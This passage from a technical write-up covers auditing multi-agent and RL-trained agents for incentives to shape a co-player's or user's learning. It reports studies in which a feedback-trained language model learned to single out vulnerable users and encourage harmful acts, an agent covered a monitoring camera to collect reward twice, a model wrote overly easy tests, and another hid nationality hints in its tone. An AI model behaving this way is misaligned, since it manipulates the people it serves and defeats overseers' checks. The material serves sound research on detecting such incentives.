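Users' interests still changed, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders changed those interests faster because they showed users the same topics more often. A designer who needs to limit the influence itself has to measure it and restrict it directly.

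The same idea could work with a learning co-player. The designer would train the agent against saved versions of a co-player that had learned without the agent, as in the experiment Kim and colleagues described. This allows long trials with no counted updates, but the designer must be able to copy the co-player and train it separately, which rules out real users.

### Horizon limits with users and overseers

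A short horizon offers little protection if an agent can influence someone and receive the reward within the same episode. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model gave a single reply. The model learned to encourage users who would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with most others.

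Limiting the optimization horizon works better against strategies that need several steps. *MONA* tested this in a gridworld where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block falling in. The agent can push both blocks in and collect the reward twice if it first uses a block to cover the camera. An agent optimized over a single step did not learn to do this, and the behavior became more likely as the horizon grew.

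A shorter horizon can also improve results when the reward is flawed. In another of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. The model earned less measured reward with one-step training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

But the protection failed when the reward for a step depended on what happened next. In a task about loan applications, the agent first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality. The researchers scored each rewrite by having a frozen model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite, even though it was optimized over only one step.

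Keeping a co-player's learning outside the objective matters for designers who want agents to cooperate without shaping each other. In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating within a round, so a bonus of more than 1 point for each cooperative move makes cooperation the better choice even with E = 1. An overseer can award the bonus for the move itself, but making it depend on whether the co-player cooperates in later episodes would bring the co-player's learning back into the objective. An agent rewarded for cooperating no matter what its co-player does is easy to exploit, so this approach suits co-players that the same designer controls.

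Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates how short a relationship has to be to remove an assistant's incentive to build a user's reliance. In one example, a message that encourages reliance lowers the assistant's approval by 0.1 points now. If the user starts with no reliance, the message adds 0.01 points in every later round, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. Over a 15-round session, the later gains from a first-round message total 0.097, less than the 0.1 points lost. Over 16 rounds they total 0.102, and the best policy starts to encourage reliance.

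This calculation is the same as for a concession in a repeated game and has the same weakness, since a message that loses less approval would be worthwhile in a shorter session. The result also assumes that the user's reliance returns to zero after each session. Clearing an assistant's memory does not reset that reliance, because the user still remembers and may have formed a habit. Oberman shows that a reset neither limits influence within a session nor undoes the effects of that influence on the user's situation. These are mathematical results about a simplified user, so the exact threshold is not a guide to how long real sessions should be.

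### Checking for leaks

With E = 1, other parts of the training process can still reward an agent for shaping its co-player's learning, so a reviewer should check at least the following.

- Checkpoint selection: Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of their model with the highest reward, as they expect developers would do. If the evaluation covers several episodes against a learning co-player, this choice favors versions that shape it. A single choice among 20 versions puts much less pressure on behavior than thousands of training updates do, but it is easy to avoid by scoring each version on one episode against a fresh co-player.

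- Hyperparameter search: A search that compares long-run results can favor shaping without touching the agent's parameters directly. In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, it could choose a learning rate so low that an agent that starts out cooperating never learns to defect. If the search can also change the discount or the trial length, it may simply undo the limit. The designer should fix those settings in advance and score the rest over the same short period as the agent's own training.

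- Population training: *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026) describes the ability to optimize what the inner training cannot as part of the appeal of outer loops. For a designer trying to exclude a co-player's learning, the same ability is the danger. *Scheming AIs* suggests that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, it was strong enough to reverse what the agents' own training taught them, although a policy with one parameter is unusually easy to select for. Scoring only the last episode is not enough, as the result at T = 1 shows. Each agent also needs a fresh co-player for the episode that determines its score.

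- Shared value functions and reward models: A value network that also serves agents with longer trials can bring their later rewards into a one-episode objective. A model that predicts long-term results can do the same. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, the recommender gradually approaches the best policy for the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate enough. Predicting clicks instead does not necessarily help. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the prediction must not include the effect of changing the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that a predictor fitted to past clicks may include it, because the earlier data can reflect how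 recommendations changed people. The reviewer should check what period the training targets cover and whether the agent's own influence shaped the data.

- Persistent memory: The reviewer should list every hidden state, saved summary, file and shared note that outlasts the sum of rewards, and confirm that the program clears it or that the designer has a reason to keep it. Where memory stays, no value estimate or selection score should include reward from after the co-player's update. The reviewer should also check what the co-player keeps.

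## Testing which side of the boundary an agent was trained on

The training code shows which actions get credit for which rewards, so a reviewer who has it can tell directly whether an agent was rewarded for shaping its co-player. Without the code, the reviewer has to infer this from the agent's behavior, which is weaker evidence because skill, exploration or a lucky starting policy can all look like shaping.

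### Tracing one unit of reward

The audit follows a single point of reward backward through the program's own calculation.

1. Record a batch of trials, and log a checksum of the co-player's parameters at the start of each episode. A change in the checksum marks an update, whatever the settings file says.
2. Replace every recorded reward and value estimate with 0, then put a single reward of 1 in a late episode of one game.
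3. Run the program's code for computing returns on the edited record, and print the credit for every earlier action. Switch off any step that subtracts the batch average, since it would give every action a nonzero number.
4. For each action that gets credit, count the co-player updates between the action and the reward. With a myopic objective, the count is always zero.
5. Set the reward back to 0 and repeat with the 1 in a value estimate just after an episode boundary. Any credit for the previous episode's actions is a leak.

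Suppose four games run in parallel, the co-player updates after every episode, and the reviewer places the 1 at the end of episode 3 in game 1. Without discounting, the rules compared above would give earlier actions the following credit.

| Rule | Episode 3, game 1 | Episodes 1 and 2, game 1 | Episodes 1 and 2, other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-episode reward** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Batch-unaware** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
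| **M-FOS** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **COALA-PG** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Credit for an action crosses one update if the action is in episode 2 and two if it is in episode 1. The pattern also shows whether the program weights parallel games correctly.

Running the code is safer than reading it. In the pseudocode of Meulemans and colleagues, when the backward pass reaches the last step of an episode, it replaces the game's running total with the average over all games. Credit therefore continues into the previous episode and spreads to every game, even though the end-of-episode check looks like a cutoff.

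Tracing a reward's effect back through the agent's memory can also be misleading. If the agent keeps its hidden state between episodes, a reward in episode 3 can change how the network stores what it observed in episode 1. The agent then learns what to remember, but its actions in episode 1 get no credit for the later reward.

Some methods need a different audit. Evolution strategies don't assign credit to individual actions, so the reviewer should find the line that sets the summed return to 0 and the line that updates the agent. Every reward added between them counts toward everything the agent did since the reset. LOLA crosses the boundary by differentiating through a simulated update, which a trace of recorded rewards would not show. When a co-player learns through memory, the checksum doesn't change, so the reviewer has to work out from the co-player's design when it begins to adapt.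 *MONA* uses a tighter boundary, ending each step at a reward or at any response from the environment that the agent could take into account.

When exact gradients are available, the reviewer can also test the objective itself. Meulemans and colleagues did this in the prisoner's dilemma with a training pool that included naive learners. They set the agents to always defect and computed which policy changes would improve the objective. The only improvement was to cooperate more often after the agent had defected and the co-player had cooperated, which rewards a naive learner for cooperating. Repeating the calculation with E = 1 would show whether this incentive comes from co-player updates included in the objective or from co-players that already reciprocate within an episode.

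### Training a twin

The most informative behavioral test is to train a second agent identically except with E = 1 in the objective, so that it sums rewards only within each episode. The second agent should still play full trials, keep its memory between episodes, and update its parameters only between trials. If it met a new co-player every episode, it would never practice against a partly trained one, and that alone could change its behavior.

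The test measures how much reward the agent gives up in early episodes. In the first episode, both agents face the same untrained co-players, so their rewards are directly comparable. In later episodes, each agent faces a co-player it has already influenced. The reviewer can copy that co-player at the start of each episode, work out the most that any policy could earn against the copy in one episode, and subtract what the agent earned. A well-trained myopic agent gives up almost nothing, while an agent rewarded across updates should give up more early on and earn more later.

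In this example with invented numbers, eight training runs of each version produce agents for 20-episode trials of the prisoner's dilemma. In the first five episodes, the full-trial agents give up 1.5 points per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. The twins give up 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference is 1.2 points, or about 1.9 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.9. With only three runs of each version and the same averages and standard deviations, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.9, and the test would be inconclusive.

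Over five episodes, the full-trial agents give up 6 points more than the twins. If they then earn 0.8 points more per episode in the remaining 15, they gain 12 points and finish 6 ahead. Without a later gain, the early losses might just be bad play.

Each of the eight runs has to be a separate training run, because extra test games with one trained agent do not show how much results vary between training runs. For instance, the spreads Khan and colleagues report for their matrix games cover 20 random co-players, so they mainly show variation between co-players.

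Exploration is the main source of false positives. An agent with memory may give up reward early to find out how its co-player plays, and a full-trial objective rewards this even if the co-player cannot be influenced. To separate exploration from shaping, a third version of the agent can be trained on full trials against saved versions of a co-player that learned without it. Exploration can then increase later reward, but shaping cannot. Only early losses beyond those of this version are evidence of shaping.

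An overseer can cause a false alarm too. An agent trained with *MONA* might make concessions because the overseer approved of them, even though no later reward from the game reinforced them.

### Freezing the co-player

Khan and colleagues tested agents against a co-player that stops learning partway through a trial, a situation the agents had not met in training. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner updated normally for two episodes, then kept the same policy for the rest of the trial. The agent could no longer change that policy, so its best plan was to stop shaping and exploit it.

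| | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| **Agent without context** | −1.25 | −1.75 |

Shaper switched to defection, which is the best reply both to a fixed co-player that always defects and to one that always cooperates. The agent without context kept using its old strategy. In this game, the players' rewards differ only when one defects against a cooperator, and the defector then gets 3 points more. The scores therefore imply that Shaper exploited its co-player in 40% of rounds, after subtracting any rounds in which the co-player exploited Shaper. For the agent without context, the figure was 17%. The paper's table labels that agent as Shaper without context, but the experiment's graphs show the Good Shepherd, which also has no memory of earlier episodes.

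This test shows whether an agent tracks its co-player's learning, but not whether training rewarded it for steering that learning. After the freeze, the co-player has no learning left to steer, and the best reply is the same whether the objective covers one episode or the whole trial. A myopic agent with memory, such as the no-influence version of LILI, could therefore pass. So could an agent that uses memory within a single episode to find best replies, as the agents of Weis and colleagues do. The Good Shepherd would fail because it cannot detect the freeze, even though its objective includes the co-player's learning.

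In the prisoner's dilemma, comparing scores with and without the freeze is more informative about the incentive. A myopic agent should benefit from an early freeze, since a naive learner that keeps learning ends up defecting, while one frozen early may still cooperate some of the time. An agent that relies on steering its co-player should score worse with the freeze. When the co-player never stopped learning, Shaper averaged −0.1 and the Good Shepherd −1.0, both better than their scores with the freeze. This fits a shaping incentive in both, but the two experiments were not designed as a matched pair, and the freeze could also have lowered the scores because it was unfamiliar to the agents.

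### Moving the end of the trial

If an agent exploits its co-player because the trial is about to end, changing the expected end should change when the exploitation starts. In the running example, where a concession gains 0.4 points in each later episode, the agent should make its last concession in episode 17 of a 20-episode trial. A myopic agent makes no concessions for the sake of later episodes, so changing the expected end should not affect its behavior.

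How to run the test depends on how the agent keeps track of time.

- **The program announces the end.** Announce a 10-episode trial and keep playing for 20. The last concession should move from episode 17 to episode 7.
- **The agent counts steps.** It has no way to know that the length has changed, so exploitation should still begin after episode 17 in a longer trial. Retraining it on 40-episode trials should move the last concession to episode 37.
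- **The prompt contains a running count.** For an agent like ShapeLLM's shaper, doubling every count would make the trial seem twice as far along without changing the proportions.

An agent might instead wait until its co-player is cooperative enough to exploit, as the COALA-PG agents may have done. Halving the co-player's learning rate helps distinguish the two explanations, because it delays exploitation that depends on the co-player's progress but not exploitation that depends on elapsed time.

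If moving the end has no effect on behavior, the agent may still have a shaping incentive. An agent trained with random ends has no reason to stop conceding at any particular point, and an agent without memory or a clock cannot time when it stops. A change in behavior is not conclusive either, because an agent may react unpredictably to an episode number or a count it never saw in training.

### Letting a third agent play the co-player

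A third agent can help show whether an agent steers its co-player or is simply robust against many kinds. One co-player learns against the agent and another learns against the agent's twin. Both co-players are then frozen, and the third agent plays each of them. Its results should differ between the two if the original agent steered its co-player, and should be similar if the original agent is only robust. Towers and colleagues found such a difference when they tested other antibodies on viruses that had evolved against long-horizon antibodies.

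Any partner influences what a co-player learns, so an untrained co-player would be a poor comparison. The test can also miss steering that only the original agent can exploit, such as training a co-player to cooperate after one particular sequence of moves. If the agent prevented its co-player from learning the game, the third agent will beat that co-player easily, which can look like successful steering.

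### Skill that looks like shaping

Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent in the Coin Game can score highly just by taking the coins before a beginner reaches them. Its scores then look the same as those of an agent that has shaped its co-player to be exploited.

Their remedy was to center each player's view of the board on that player. This probably helped beginners because a coin one step to the left then looks the same wherever the player is. To test this, they trained beginners against a skilled naive learner and two greedy players. The beginners learned to collect about as many coins as their opponents.

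They also measured how much reward an agent could earn through skill alone. As in the prisoner's dilemma gridworld, they trained a new naive learner against a frozen one. The frozen agent, called the pre-trained naive baseline, can play the game but was never rewarded for shaping. The table gives average rewards per episode in the revised game.

| | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | 4.6 | −3.4 |
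| **Good Shepherd** | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| **Pre-trained naive baseline** | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| **Two naive learners trained together** | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Ordinary skill therefore explains little of Shaper's score. However, Shaper had thousands of trials in which keeping coins from beginners could raise its reward, while the baseline agent had no reason to practice this. A reviewer should also count the coins that co-players collect while playing the agent under test.

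Shaper's choices are better evidence than its score. Shaper took a coin of its own color 15% of the time when neither player had taken a coin yet, and 25% of the time when the co-player had already cooperated by taking a coin of that player's own color. An agent that took every coin it could reach would have no reason to respond to cooperation this way.

The Good Shepherd has no memory, but it did as well as Shaper in the Coin Game because two players and a coin on the same square reveal a recent defection. Random placement produces that arrangement only 0.12% of the time, and only at the start of an episode. The Coin Game is therefore a poor test of whether an agent uses memory to track its co-player's learning.

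Starting policies can cause false positives too. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner a count of outcomes. The count seemed to help it in Chicken, where it won four of five runs, but the apparent benefit disappeared when they changed the co-player's letters. With the original letters, the player with the count drove straight while its co-player swerved in 40% of rounds at the start of training. With the new letters, the reverse outcome started at 46%. Even without this bias, if each player were equally likely to win each run, a given player would win at least four of five about 19% of the time. A reviewer should repeat any apparent success with different starting policies.

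### When a test finds nothing

A negative result does not show that an agent had no incentive to shape its co-player. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "pursued" only if the learner acts on it. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that training exposes it to because it has too little capacity or training, another incentive is stronger, or it is unlucky. They made their unit tests extremely simple so that these explanations would be unlikely.

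Agents trained with the M-FOS and batch-unaware rules defected from the start of 20-episode trials, so a reviewer who looked only at their behavior might wrongly conclude that their objective was myopic.

Chance can have the same effect. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained five shapers in Chicken with the two moves listed in reverse order and a temporary bonus for exploring. Four learned to drive straight while their co-players swerved, and earned about 3 points per round. The fifth had the same objective but never explored driving straight, and both players kept swerving.

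Before relying on a negative result, a reviewer should run the same test on an agent already known to shape co-players in that game. If the test misses shaping in that agent, it cannot rule out shaping in others. The reviewer should also report the smallest effect the test could have detected. In the invented twin comparison, eight runs of each version could not distinguish a difference smaller than about 0.7 points per episode from zero.

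If the audit finds credit that crosses an update, the reviewer should treat the incentive as present even if the agent's behavior looks myopic. Based on the results from the simulated news service, more training or a more capable network may be enough for the agent to act on that incentive.

If the audit finds no such credit but the agent still gives up early reward, the reviewer should look for an outer loop that selects agents on later results. Another possible cause is a correlation between past and current actions, as in the Q-learning runs.
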